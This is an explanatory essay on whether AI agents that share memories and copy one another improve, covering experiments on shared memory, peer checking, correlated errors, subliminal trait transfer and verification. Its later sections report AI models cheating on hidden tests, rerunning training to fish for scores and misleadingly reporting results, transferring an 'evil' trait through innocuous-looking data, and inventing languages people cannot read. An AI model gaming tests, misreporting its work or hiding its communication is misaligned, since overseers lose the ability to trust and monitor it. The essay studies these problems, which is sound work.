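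Developers also have to decide which logs to train on, and keeping only clear successes leaves out useful experience. When Hu and colleagues raised the standard an attempt had to meet to enter memory, agents with only their own experience scored about 2.6 points lower, probably because fewer attempts qualified. That experiment used written memories, but training on logs involves the same choice. Success is also much easier to recognise in some jobs than in others. A program either passes its tests or doesn't, while it may take years to find out whether business advice was good. A fact that appears in one log out of a million will probably have little effect on the weights.

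Patel relays a suggestion by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that agents could do different jobs and a central model could later learn from all of them in batches, by distillation. Patel expects diminishing returns. The first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a great deal, the next 1,000 would learn less, and the millionth would probably learn little of importance that the others hadn't. This seems right for general skills. Each new instance might still learn a lot about its own client, but that knowledge would be of little use to the others.

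A reader who replied to Patel's essay is more optimistic. The reader argues that even if AI needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a skill, a company could have tens of thousands of copies gathering it. With 10,000 copies, this would take a tenth of the time a person needs. The reader concedes that this works only for skills that many copies can practise at once, which excludes fighting wars, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

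### Whose experience is it?

Much of what agents learn at work concerns somebody's private business. A firm would like its agents to learn from everyone else's, but it may not want to share what they learn with its competitors. The firm is in much the same position as the Baule weavers who kept secrets from their apprentices.

ShareMem and MemCo deal with this by separating general procedures from particular details. ShareMem keeps each user's preferences in a store that other users' agents can't search. MemCo keeps the full record of each attempt with the agent that made it, and shares only abstract procedures and counts of how often they worked. But removing names and values doesn't always make a lesson anonymous. Advice on closing a chipmaker's accounts during a takeover could reveal the takeover to anyone who knows the industry. Hu and colleagues used public benchmarks and write that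 real deployments should require consent and safeguards against unintended sharing.

Keeping preferences private also improved performance. Hu and colleagues tried a version that let agents retrieve other users' preferences, labelled as other people's, but reserved seven of the ten places for the agent's own user. All four models had lower average scores with this version than with ShareMem on both the service tasks and the coding test. In some failed attempts, agents applied another user's preferences despite the labels and explicit instructions not to.

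Removing private details can also remove most of a lesson's value. A warning that a particular company's date fields are unreliable is useful to every agent working for that company and shouldn't reach anyone else. The general version, "check the date fields", could go to everyone, but a good model would gain little from it. It makes sense to share lessons like this within a single organisation. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a possible future in which companies pay for custom weights trained on their own code, internal documents and public Slack messages.

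Even within a company, some information is restricted, so an agent that helps with salaries can't share everything it learns with one that helps with sales. With written memories, software can check permissions whenever an agent retrieves an entry, and delete the entry if someone withdraws consent. Knowledge trained into a model's weights can't be controlled this way, because everyone who uses the model shares the same file. To remove one customer's contribution reliably, the developers may have to go back to an earlier version and retrain it.

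## Do groups of AI agents that copy from one another improve?

The shared-memory experiments mostly measured how much agents gained from a fixed store of lessons. A ratchet also requires that gains last, that later gains build on earlier ones, and that the group ends up doing better than the same agents would have done working separately with the same resources.

It is easy to skip comparing a group of agents that share what they learn with agents that work independently using the same resources. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) mentions that OpenAI coordinated roughly 10,000 agents on its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This shows that large groups of agents can do important work, but not whether the agents learned much from one another or just made many attempts.

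A group of agents can outperform a single agent even if its members never communicate. Suppose each of five agents has a 60 percent chance of answering a question correctly, and they make their mistakes independently. A majority vote is then right 68 percent of the time, and there is a 99 percent chance that at least one agent is right. If the five agents score 65 percent after a long discussion, they have done better than a single agent but worse than a majority vote without discussion.

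*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares each group with independent agents that use as many tokens as the group. It uses three baselines: a single agent, a majority vote, and pass@n, the chance that at least one independent agent is right. Pass@n is the hardest to beat, because even a perfect judge picking the best of the independent answers could only match it. A group that beats it must have produced answers that none of its members would have found alone.

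### Agents that check one another's solutions

Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, set out to build a ratchet on purpose. The system, called POLIS, is a group of four different models with 1 to 4 billion weights. It repeats a loop:

1. A generator produces new problems and makes them harder when the group is solving most of them.
2. Each model works on the problems independently.
3. The other models check each solution, and the system discards it unless all of them approve.
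4. The models rank the approved solutions for qualities such as clarity, and the best go into a shared memory of limited size.
5. Once 1,024 approved solutions have accumulated, the system trains an adapter for each model on them, so that the group's discoveries end up in every member's weights.

Zhuang tested the models on three mathematics benchmarks and one benchmark of graduate-level science questions. The table shows their average scores and those of the best method that trains each model alone.

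| Model | Before training | Best solo method | POLIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitCPM4-1B | 31.6 | 44.5 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.0 | 49.4 | 55.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 45.5 | 51.9 | 55.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 51.8 | 55.6 | 60.6 |

POLIS raised scores by 8.8 to 18.9 points over the base models, but by only 2.9 to 6.5 points over the best solo method. The best solo method therefore achieved about two-thirds of the improvement without a group. The gains also varied by benchmark. The smallest model's score rose from 34 to 70 percent on one mathematics benchmark, but only from 3.0 to 4.9 percent on AIME24, a gain of about half a problem on a set of 30 competition problems.

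Zhuang then removed parts of the system to find out which of them mattered.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 54.8 |
| Without shared memory | 49.6 |
| Without ranking of approved solutions | 47.8 |
| Without weight updates | 45.5 |
| Without peer checking | 37.8 |

The base models averaged 41.5, so without peer checking the group ended up worse than it had started. It still kept and shared everything, which now included wrong solutions, and the models trained on those too. Removing the shared memory did less harm than removing the weight updates, which suggests these small models gained more from training on a solution than from looking it up. Removing any one of the three parts that control which problems the group works on had the smallest effect, lowering the score by 1.2 to 2.0 points.

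The mixed group also improved faster and levelled off higher than groups of same-sized models. Weaker models gained the most from being in a mixed group, and stronger ones didn't get worse. Some of the improvement is probably ordinary distillation, since the weaker models trained on solutions that stronger models had written. But Gemma3-4B started with the highest scores, so it had no better model to imitate, and it still finished 5 points above the best solo method.

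POLIS stores its gains in the models' weights, where they last, so it meets that condition. The evidence that it meets the others is weaker. Scores rose each round, but a single model usually improves with more training too, so the rise doesn't prove that later solutions depended on earlier ones. Zhuang also didn't give the methods equal budgets. When all four models answer a problem, the group writes four solutions and runs twelve checks, while a model training alone doesn't need the checks.

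### Copying on a budget

Jha and colleagues made the comparison at equal cost. Their agents had no common goal. Each earned rewards only for its own tasks and could choose to copy from the others.

The simpler of the two experiments resembles a row of 25 slot machines with different average payouts. Ten agents play for 100 rounds. In each round, an agent may look at which machine another agent just played and how much that machine paid out, and then it plays one itself. Deciding which agent to watch and deciding which machine to play share a single allowance of 4,096 tokens.

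A simple program that weighed its own experience against other players' earned about 0.26 more per round than a version that couldn't watch anyone, so copying could help. None of the three language models reliably benefited from it. They earned 30 to 52 percent less per token when they could watch others, although the drop was statistically clear only for GPT-OSS-20B.

The agents usually copied good choices. In 93 percent of the cases where a GPT-OSS-20B agent played a machine it had copied, that machine was better than the best one it had found by itself. But agents that had seen a good machine stopped trying others, so the group explored less. Some agents also used up their tokens deciding whom to watch and had none left to play. Qwen3-14B agents completed a play in 81 percent of rounds when they could watch others and in 98 percent when they couldn't.

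The researchers tried to fix both problems. In one version they reserved half of each agent's tokens for playing, and in another they made agents try a new machine, without watching anyone, in 15 percent of rounds. Each fix worked on the problem it was meant for, but copying still didn't reliably help.

In the other experiment, agents could improve what they copied. Groups of five wrote skill files for answering requests with several requirements that a program can check. In each round, an agent could revise a skill, test one, copy the skill that another agent had just used, or leave its collection alone. Jha and colleagues counted every token the group used for learning, including those used to develop the skills that agents copied.

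| | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds spent copying | 36% | 8% |
| Accuracy compared with solo learners at equal cost, in points | +0.14 ± 0.35 | +0.98 ± 0.85 |
| Final skills that one agent revised, another copied and then someone revised again | 83% | 57% |
| Separate starting points behind the five final skills | 1 | 2.3 |
| The same for solo learners | 4.8 | 5 |

Jha and colleagues conclude that copying helped the groups learn more efficiently but not more effectively. With copying, GPT-OSS-120B used a third fewer tokens, and GLM-5.3-Flash was 1.3 points more accurate on average over the run, though solo learners had caught up by the end. Part of the token saving came from the rules, which required a test on 100 examples for every revised skill but not for copied ones.

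The last two rows of the table are more worrying. Agents did copy skills from one another and revise them, as a ratchet requires. But by the end of a typical GPT-OSS run, all five agents were using descendants of one early revision, and anything the other four might have developed was lost.

Copying at the right time seems to help. When the researchers gave each agent exactly four chances to copy, GLM's agents finished 2.4 points higher with the chances spread over the whole run than with all four in the first ten rounds. The agents with spread-out chances finished 3.0 points above solo learners, although this compares final accuracy, not accuracy at equal cost. About a fifth of the skills that agents copied early were the file everyone had started with, compared with 4 percent with later copying.

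It may also help to take the decision of whether to revise or copy away from the models. Jha and colleagues tried a rule that chose at random, each round, between revising a skill and copying one from another agent. Its final accuracy was within about a point of that of full independent search, and it used less than a quarter as many learning tokens. When both methods used equal numbers of learning tokens, the random rule beat independent search by 1.6 points with GLM, a difference that was statistically significant before any correction for the number of comparisons. A more sophisticated rule for choosing whom to copy had no clear advantage over the random one, perhaps because the agents all had similar skills by then.

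### Do the members know different things?

These agents all practised on the same 100 examples, so copying a skill saved an agent some work but gave it no new data. He and colleagues tested groups in which each member had information the others lacked.

Debate, a shared message board, and a coordinator that hands out parts of the job are three established ways of organising a group of agents. When every agent could see the whole question, none of the three beat a majority vote on any of six benchmarks. The agents had little to tell one another that the others didn't already know.

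In a test called HiddenBench, by contrast, each of four agents has only some of the facts needed for a decision, and the facts they all have point to a wrong answer. Agents that forwarded their private facts were right 96 percent of the time. They used about as many tokens as six independent agents, and the chance that at least one of those six would have been right was 65 percent. Agents that debated for two rounds used more tokens and were right only 69 percent of the time, because they passed on conclusions drawn from partial facts, and the others believed them.

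Human knowledge is often spread across many people. The BaYaka, a hunter-gatherer people in Congo, use 32 medicinal plants, but *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture in animals, humans and machines* cites a study that found no individual knew them all. Copies of one AI model start with identical knowledge, so they have little to share until they have worked with different documents, customers or experiments.

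He and colleagues also trained groups of AI agents on the groups' own work. Four copies of Qwen3.5-9B worked on problems together, an automatic check picked out the successful attempts, and the researchers trained the next generation on those. A new generation replaced the old one only if it did better on problems that no earlier round had used.

On puzzles about stacking blocks, the group's success rate rose from 61 to 95 percent over four generations. Most of the improvement came in the first generation, with successive gains on fresh problems of 29.5, 8.0, 2.4 and 2.1 points. Some of it may reflect shorter reasoning, since the share of model calls that hit the token limit fell from 60 to 27 percent. He and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a shrinking supply of useful problems, because a group learns from problems it can solve some of the time, and fewer of these remain as it improves.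 POLIS addresses this by generating harder problems as it runs.

On HiddenBench-style problems, the group's accuracy rose from 51 to 89 percent over five generations, while agents that trained on their own solo work stayed far behind. An agent from the trained group was still right less than 18 percent of the time when it worked alone, so it had learned to pool facts with the others. The training could hardly have taught much more, because the check accepted the answer that the original model usually gave when it had all the facts.

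The best test of whether gains build on earlier gains used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players have incomplete information. The group's score rose from 0 to about 4.5 out of 25 over six generations. A comparison group always trained on games from one fixed generation instead of the latest. By the third generation, it scored 2.9, while the group that learned from its latest games scored 4.1. This is good evidence that gains built on earlier ones, although 4.5 out of 25 is still poor play and the last two increases were too small to be sure of.

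### Many useful objects or one best one

In most of these experiments, agents look for one good answer or method. Subhadeep Pal, Fiona Wang and Markus Buehler instead studied whole collections of technology in a simulation called SwarmWorld, published in August 2026. Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026) describes hundreds of initially identical agents that gather materials, build objects and write programs to control them. The researchers then remove the agents, and a simulator tests whether the objects keep working under disturbances the agents never encountered. The score therefore depends on how the objects perform, not on what the agents say about them.

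The researchers compared these societies with the best result from many separate attempts by isolated agents. Societies that shared a world developed a broader and more resilient range of technologies, but isolated agents remained competitive at producing the single strongest object. The paper concludes that interaction brings only "a bounded form of swarm advantage" (quoted by Downes, 2026, in *SwarmWorld*). Interaction helps most when success depends on building and maintaining many technologies, and less when the aim is to find one exceptional object.

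Many separate attempts make a record more likely, because only one agent has to get lucky. But keeping a large collection in working order takes continuing effort from agents that can see what needs repair. In SwarmWorld, some agents became explorers, builders or caretakers without being assigned those roles. Most reuse began when an agent came across an existing object rather than hearing about it. Agents could also read and rerun each other's control programs.

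In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents with limited lifespans must find food in a simulated world, and they can reproduce and leave written artefacts that later agents read and change. Some artefacts developed into branching families, with later versions building on earlier ones. But the agents had no set goal, and a language model assessed the results afterwards, so this is better evidence that artefacts accumulate than that they become more useful.

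In *GLOSSOGEN*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) tested whether newcomers can learn something the group invented. One agent sees a sick alien's symptoms and another has the treatment instructions. Each character they send uses up a second of the patient's time. With a limit of 150 characters and a chance to talk things over between rounds, strong models such as Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4 often invented compact languages that people can't understand. Two weaker models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, didn't.

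The researchers then replaced one of the agents with a newcomer. It saw earlier messages and the actions that accompanied them, but not the discussions in which the others had agreed on what the words meant. Newcomers learned the language from seeing it used and asked about terms they couldn't work out. Even models too weak to invent such a language could learn one. A group can therefore preserve an invention that some of its members could not have made, as human groups do. But these languages would make the agents harder for people to monitor.

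### Spreading a solution without losing the others

The narrowing that Jha and colleagues found has a parallel in human groups. *Collective minds* describes an experiment that Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd published in 2016. Groups of six people tried to discover virtual chemical compounds at three levels, each building on the one before. Some groups worked all together throughout, while others split into three pairs and swapped partners twice. The groups that split into pairs got further, even though their members had access to fewer of the others' discoveries at any one time.

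Suppose six agents are looking for ways to catch faulty invoices. One has a method that catches 60 percent of them, and another has an unrelated method that catches 30 percent. If all six can see each other's work, they adopt the better method and improve it until it catches 80 percent. If they split into two separate teams of three, one team improves the better method only to 75 percent and the other improves the weaker one to 60 percent, so the connected group is ahead so far.

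Then the two teams share their methods and run both on every invoice. If the methods make their mistakes independently, together they miss 10 percent of the faulty invoices (25 percent of 40 percent) and catch 90 percent.

The connected group could also go back to the method it abandoned, if somebody saved the file. Adding it in its original form would take the group from 80 to 86 percent. An exact archive can therefore recover some of what the group lost by agreeing too early, but it can't contain improvements that nobody made. Splitting up can also be a mistake if both methods catch mostly the same invoices, because combining them then adds little and the two teams end up with not much more than 75 percent.

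How closely connected a group should be depends on its goal. In the model from *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, adding links between individuals always raised the highest level of development and steadily reduced the number of different innovations, while the average payoff was greatest with a moderate number of links. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* reports a similar trade-off. Skill jumped suddenly once individuals had about five links on average, but variety was higher below that point because fewer individuals were working on the same things.

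Close connections also help human groups avoid losing knowledge, according to simulations described in *The origins of human cumulative culture*. AI agents can preserve knowledge in saved files instead, so they should be able to work more separately than people can, as long as someone eventually combines their results.

This may also help explain why sharing broadened the range of technologies in SwarmWorld but narrowed the range of skills in Jha and colleagues' experiment. SwarmWorld's agents could see only what was near them, and they formed separate technological neighbourhoods with a few connections between them. In Jha and colleagues' experiment, any agent could copy from any of the other four in any round. TerraLingua cites earlier research in which groups of language models innovated most when they were only partly connected.

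Agents may do better with sharing rules that adapt to the situation than with a fixed network. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) used a language model to search for rules about what agents should share and with whom. In groups of ten simulated agents, the best rules outperformed every fixed pattern tested, including one modelled on the bands and camps of hunter-gatherers. Such rules can take into account, for example, whether the learner already has the ingredients for a recipe.

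### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks. Agents gain a lot from one another when they hold different facts or must keep many things working, but much less when they all see the same question and need a single answer. Mathematics problems are of the second kind, yet POLIS still did better than solo training. Its members were different models, though, so they could bring different methods to the same problem, while each of Jha and colleagues' groups consisted of copies of one model.

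POLIS and the solo methods also had different budgets. An equal budget might eliminate POLIS's lead of 2.9 to 6.5 points over the best solo method, or it might not, since peer checking could help enough to justify the resources it uses. Jha and colleagues' result also depends on how many tokens it takes to decide what to copy. In their experiments, each agent had to use a language model to decide whether and whom to copy, which sometimes took more tokens than the copied information was worth. The random rule did better partly because applying it took almost no tokens.

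The systems also differ in how they select solutions. In POLIS, every solution has to pass the other models' checks, which works only if those models don't all make the same mistakes. He and colleagues used a simulator or a game score where they could. They also found that having a model with 27 billion weights choose among answers from models with 9 billion beat a majority vote on all four benchmarks where they tried it. But poor judgement of results can't be the whole explanation, because Jha and colleagues' agents had reliable scores and usually copied something better than what they had. They were worse at deciding when to stop copying and search for themselves.

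POLIS requires all its members to work on the problems before they see anyone else's solutions, so copying never replaces independent search. In Jha and colleagues' experiments it often did, because agents couldn't copy and revise in the same round.

Stronger models could benefit less from collaboration, or more. In POLIS, the two smallest models gained more than the two largest, and *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) argues that good enough models may stop benefiting from teamwork. But only the stronger models in the alien-patient experiment could invent a language to save time. Stronger models don't need help with problems they can solve alone, but they may still cooperate better on problems too big for one model.

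Jha and colleagues' agents also had a reason to copy too much, because each was after its own reward, while the benefits of searching were shared with the others. A company that runs thousands of instances can avoid this by assigning some to explore and limiting copying to set times. It would then have to pay for many searches that find nothing.

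## How are errors kept out of what gets copied?

Exact copying preserves mistakes as well as discoveries. If an agent saves the lesson "sort by invoice number" and the invoice numbers turn out to be out of order, a thousand other instances receive the same bad advice. The group therefore has to remove errors deliberately through verification, which means checking that a result or lesson is correct before others rely on it.

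Suppose agents propose 1,000 lessons for a shared store, and 100 of them are wrong. A checker passes 95 percent of the right ones, so 855 get in. If it catches 90 percent of the wrong ones, 10 wrong lessons get in, and 1.2 percent of the store is wrong (10 of 865). If the checker tends to miss the same errors as the agents that wrote the lessons, and catches only 40 percent, 60 wrong lessons get in, which is 6.6 percent of the store.

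Agents usually retrieve several lessons at once, which raises their chance of getting a wrong one. An agent that retrieves five lessons from a store that is 6.6 percent wrong has a 29 percent chance of getting at least one wrong lesson, compared with 6 percent when the better checker has filtered the store. The store's error rate also depends on how many of the proposals are wrong. If half are wrong, the better checker leaves a store that is 9.5 percent wrong and the worse one leaves a store that is 39 percent wrong. In Zhuang's POLIS experiment, the group ended up worse than it had started when there was no peer checking.

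### Checkers with the same blind spots

Models have correlated errors when they tend to get the same questions wrong, so they fail to catch one another's mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, this happened 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

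Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. But using models from different companies doesn't solve the problem, because the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, whoever had built them. This may be because good models get the easy questions right and mostly fail on those with a plausible wrong answer. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

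The researchers also used one model's answers as the answer key for marking the others. This judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, so weaker models scored too high, especially those from its own company. It also marked right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself, so stronger models scored too low. This is a particular problem for a ratchet, because such a checker rejects improvements on its own answers.

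Suppose such a judge also gets half of the questions wrong that the author got wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer to 60 percent of those, the judge passes 30 percent of all the author's wrong answers. If they agreed only by chance, it would pass 17 percent.

Asking more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, but that doesn't show the group knew all those answers and only failed to use them. Some of it must be luck, because 15 models guessing at random on a four-option question would include a right answer 98.7 percent of the time.

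Neither study tested copies of one model checking each other, but copies have the same weights and so presumably the same misconceptions. They can make different slips, though, so a copy that starts with a fresh context and happens to choose different words may well notice a miscalculation or a forgotten step. Suppose 40 of the 100 wrong lessons come from slips and 60 from misconceptions. A copy that catches every slip but no misconceptions has a catch rate of 40 percent, as in the example, and nine more copies would leave the same 60 wrong lessons in the store.

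A different kind of check catches many more errors. If somebody runs the code or compares the lesson with the client's own records, and this catches 90 percent of the wrong lessons the copies missed, only 6 remain. Even if the check also rejects 5 percent of the right lessons, less than 1 percent of the stored lessons are then wrong. A company with thousands of instances of one model can easily run many checks, but many of them will duplicate each other.

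### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Even a perfect check of each item can miss something when developers use the material to train another model. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can take on a teacher's traits from data that seem to have nothing to do with them. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed largely the same procedure:

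1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A program discards every reply that contains anything other than numbers in the right format.
3. The researchers train a student on the remaining replies. The student starts from the same weights as the teacher did but never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student what its favourite animal is.

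The student often names the cat. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of the experiment in which it did so 87 percent of the time after training on 25,800 number sequences.

The instruction changes the teacher's internal processing, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. One explanation is that training a student with the same weights to produce similar numbers also pushes it towards the teacher in other respects. In a model whose neurons are arranged differently, the adjustments that reproduce the numbers needn't have anything to do with cats. Merging needs a common starting point for a similar reason.

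In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how similar a teacher and student must be for the student to pick up the teacher's preference for an animal. They used versions of Pythia, a small model with 160 million weights, some of which began training from different random weights or read the training text in a different order. As controls, they trained students on numbers from a teacher with no preference. The table shows how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal was stronger than in every control, and how much the probability of naming that animal typically rose in those runs.

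| What teacher and student had in common | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same random starting weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A common starting point therefore makes a very large difference, though it isn't necessary. The medians in the lower rows overstate the usual effect because they leave out the many runs that didn't beat the controls. But in one run where teacher and student had neither in common, the preference rose by 61 points, so using different models doesn't guarantee that a preference won't transfer.

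Results for larger models are mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, two unrelated model families. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), Dong, Liu and colleagues did find some transfer between families. They told a Qwen model that it was GPT and removed all mentions of that name from its output. A Gemma model trained on 100,000 of the resulting examples then ranked GPT first among its possible identities.

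Dong and colleagues also tested a harmful trait by instructing a teacher to be evil and training students only on numbers it generated. Across 300 questions, three AI judges rated 2.0 percent of a control student's answers unsafe, compared with 10.7 percent after training on 10,000 examples and 33.7 percent after 40,000. Human judges gave similar ratings. The students were still about as likely as before to begin their replies to harmful requests with a refusal, so checking only for refusals would have missed the change.

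Useful skills can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters with 97.6 percent accuracy wrote answers to unrelated instructions. A copy of the original model that trained on those answers got better at counting letters but remained far behind the teacher. When the student was a different model, Nemotron, it scored 9.5 percent, practically the same as its control.

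Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning is a reliable channel. In their experiments, it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of an adapter, and it depended heavily on the system prompt. One student named the wolf 50 percent of the time with the system prompt used in training and 13 percent without it, compared with 9 percent for the original model.

It seems too strong to call the effect an artifact of adapters, though, because Tang and colleagues saw it in Pythia when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues found that training all the weights can also transfer a preference but takes far more data, and that the smallest adapters transfer it best. With 25,800 sequences, a student with all its weights trained named the cat only 3 percent of the time. Developers often use small adapters to limit forgetting, which may make this problem worse.

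Training the next version of a model on its instances' logs is similar to these experiments, because teacher and student start with the same weights. If a shop instructs its instances to favour the shop's own brand, the model's developers could delete every mention of the brand from the logs, and the next version might still pick up some of that preference. The preference would probably be weak, because one shop's logs would be a small part of the data, while in the experiments every example came from a teacher with the trait.

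Developers can also test the trained model instead of relying on data checks. Dong and colleagues recommend testing at the scale they plan to use, because small trials can miss a trait. With 1,000 examples, the teacher's preference stood out from the alternatives for only 2 of 16 animals; with 40,000, it stood out for 14. The choice of questions also matters, because Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in replies to everyday requests.

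### Sources, dates and permission to write

Written lessons are easier to correct than weights, but someone must first know which entry is wrong and what else depends on it. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, list four ways a shared memory can fail. Agents may see entries that aren't meant for them, keep using outdated ones, find entries that contradict each other, or be unable to trace an entry to its source. Their system, MemClaw, therefore stores metadata with each entry, including who wrote it and when, which earlier entries it came from, who may see it, and whether a newer entry has replaced it.

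If one agent wrongly reports that a client's invoice numbers are out of order, and 40 other agents read this and repeat it in their own lessons, the claim appears to have 41 independent confirmations unless the agents record their sources. A record of sources lets anyone see that the claim rests on a single observation. If that observation turns out to be wrong, software can find the other 40 entries and flag them.

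Margalit and colleagues tested their software on 50 chains of four entries each, in which an agent recorded a problem, a possible cause, a fix and a check of the fix. The software traced every chain from the last entry back to the first and found the right author at each step. The team had to slow down the writing of entries because MemClaw accepts only ten a second from each customer, and a rejected entry breaks the chain.

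Replacing outdated entries was harder. The researchers wrote 200 pairs of contradictory entries, such as two different locations for the same service. In the 90 cases where the system accepted both, it marked the older entry as outdated every time, within about six seconds. But it rejected 206 of the 400 entries before checking them for contradictions, because a duplicate filter ran first and treated entries like "the service runs in region A" and "the service runs in region B" as almost identical. Some of these rejections occurred because the test entries were repetitive, so the rate in real use may be lower. Still, a duplicate filter can block corrections, and checking for contradictions first would avoid this.

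Preferring the newest entry has a drawback too, because a mistaken new entry can replace a correct old one. Marking old entries as outdated instead of deleting them, as MemClaw does, lets somebody restore them. Limiting who can write also helps. MemClaw has four levels of trust. Agents at the lowest level can only read, those at the next can write to their own group's memory, and only those at the highest can write to another group's. A company could use such levels to let new or untested agents propose lessons that a more trusted agent has to approve.

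Such rules also need testing. When Margalit and colleagues first tested their system, an agent at the second-lowest level could fetch another group's entry if it had the entry's identifier, because the software looked up who was asking but didn't use the result. The developers fixed this within a day, and all 36 later attempts failed. The researchers were testing their own product and didn't compare it with any other, although they reported its faults. They also tested the records and not whether the lessons were right, and a perfect chain of sources can lead back to a wrong observation.

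### Where checking is cheap and where it isn't

In mathematics, a program can do most of the checking. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted on his blog that in November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, and that both came with versions for Lean. The theorem says that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity defined for a table of numbers, grows faster than any polynomial in the table's size.

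Lean applies its rules mechanically rather than judging whether an argument sounds right, so it doesn't share a language model's blind spots. Somebody still has to check that the statement in Lean matches the intended theorem, since a flawless proof of the wrong statement would also pass, but that means reading a few definitions instead of a whole proof. Once Lean has accepted a theorem, any number of people or AI systems can build on it without checking the proof again, which makes mathematics close to an ideal case for exact copying.

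Software is also fairly easy to check because programs can run tests automatically. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and models sometimes pass them without doing the work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol handles software tasks and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. It detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested the same way. In some attempts, the model made intermediate submissions containing code that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. If a shared memory accepts every solution that passes its tests, it will accept cheats like this along with real solutions.

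AI research is much harder to check. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which models tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The published method trains a model on feedback about its own earlier mistakes. Neither of the models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had seen that method. Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

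On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training. After Epoch AI adjusted for the slowdown, the figure fell to 15 percent. Most of the idea seems to have come from earlier work that Sol had already been exposed to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs to get a good score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or weren't new.

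Repeating runs and keeping the best score can make a useless method look good. Suppose a method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 20 runs will be about 1.9 points above the average. If an agent saves this as "the method adds 1.9 points", other agents may spend weeks building on it. A few fresh runs would usually expose the mistake, but each one takes expensive chip time. Lean, by contrast, can recheck a proof on an ordinary computer. Epoch AI's researchers had to check every result themselves.

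This was a single research problem, and newer models did better on it but still didn't fully match the human result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score but had probably memorised the published method, which its write-up didn't mention. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two other case studies, in which agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors judged the results and rejected both. Review by the few people who know a question best is probably the most reliable check on such work, but they couldn't review thousands of results a day.

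Checking may also get harder as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

In the growth equation, *a* counts only new items worth keeping, so in fields like this it can be limited by how much a group can check. If a group can check 200 proposals a day, going from 1,000 proposals a day to 10,000 adds nothing to the store unless the group gets better at choosing which ones to check. Software firms have a similar problem when code queues up for review.

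### Papers that their authors may not understand

Even when a proof is easy to check, checking it doesn't show whether the result deserves attention or whether anybody understands it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027 because of this problem. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The committee worried about the number of papers, their quality, and speakers who couldn't answer basic questions about their own results. STOC had received about 800 papers for each of its previous two conferences, while submissions to ICLR, a large AI conference, had risen from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

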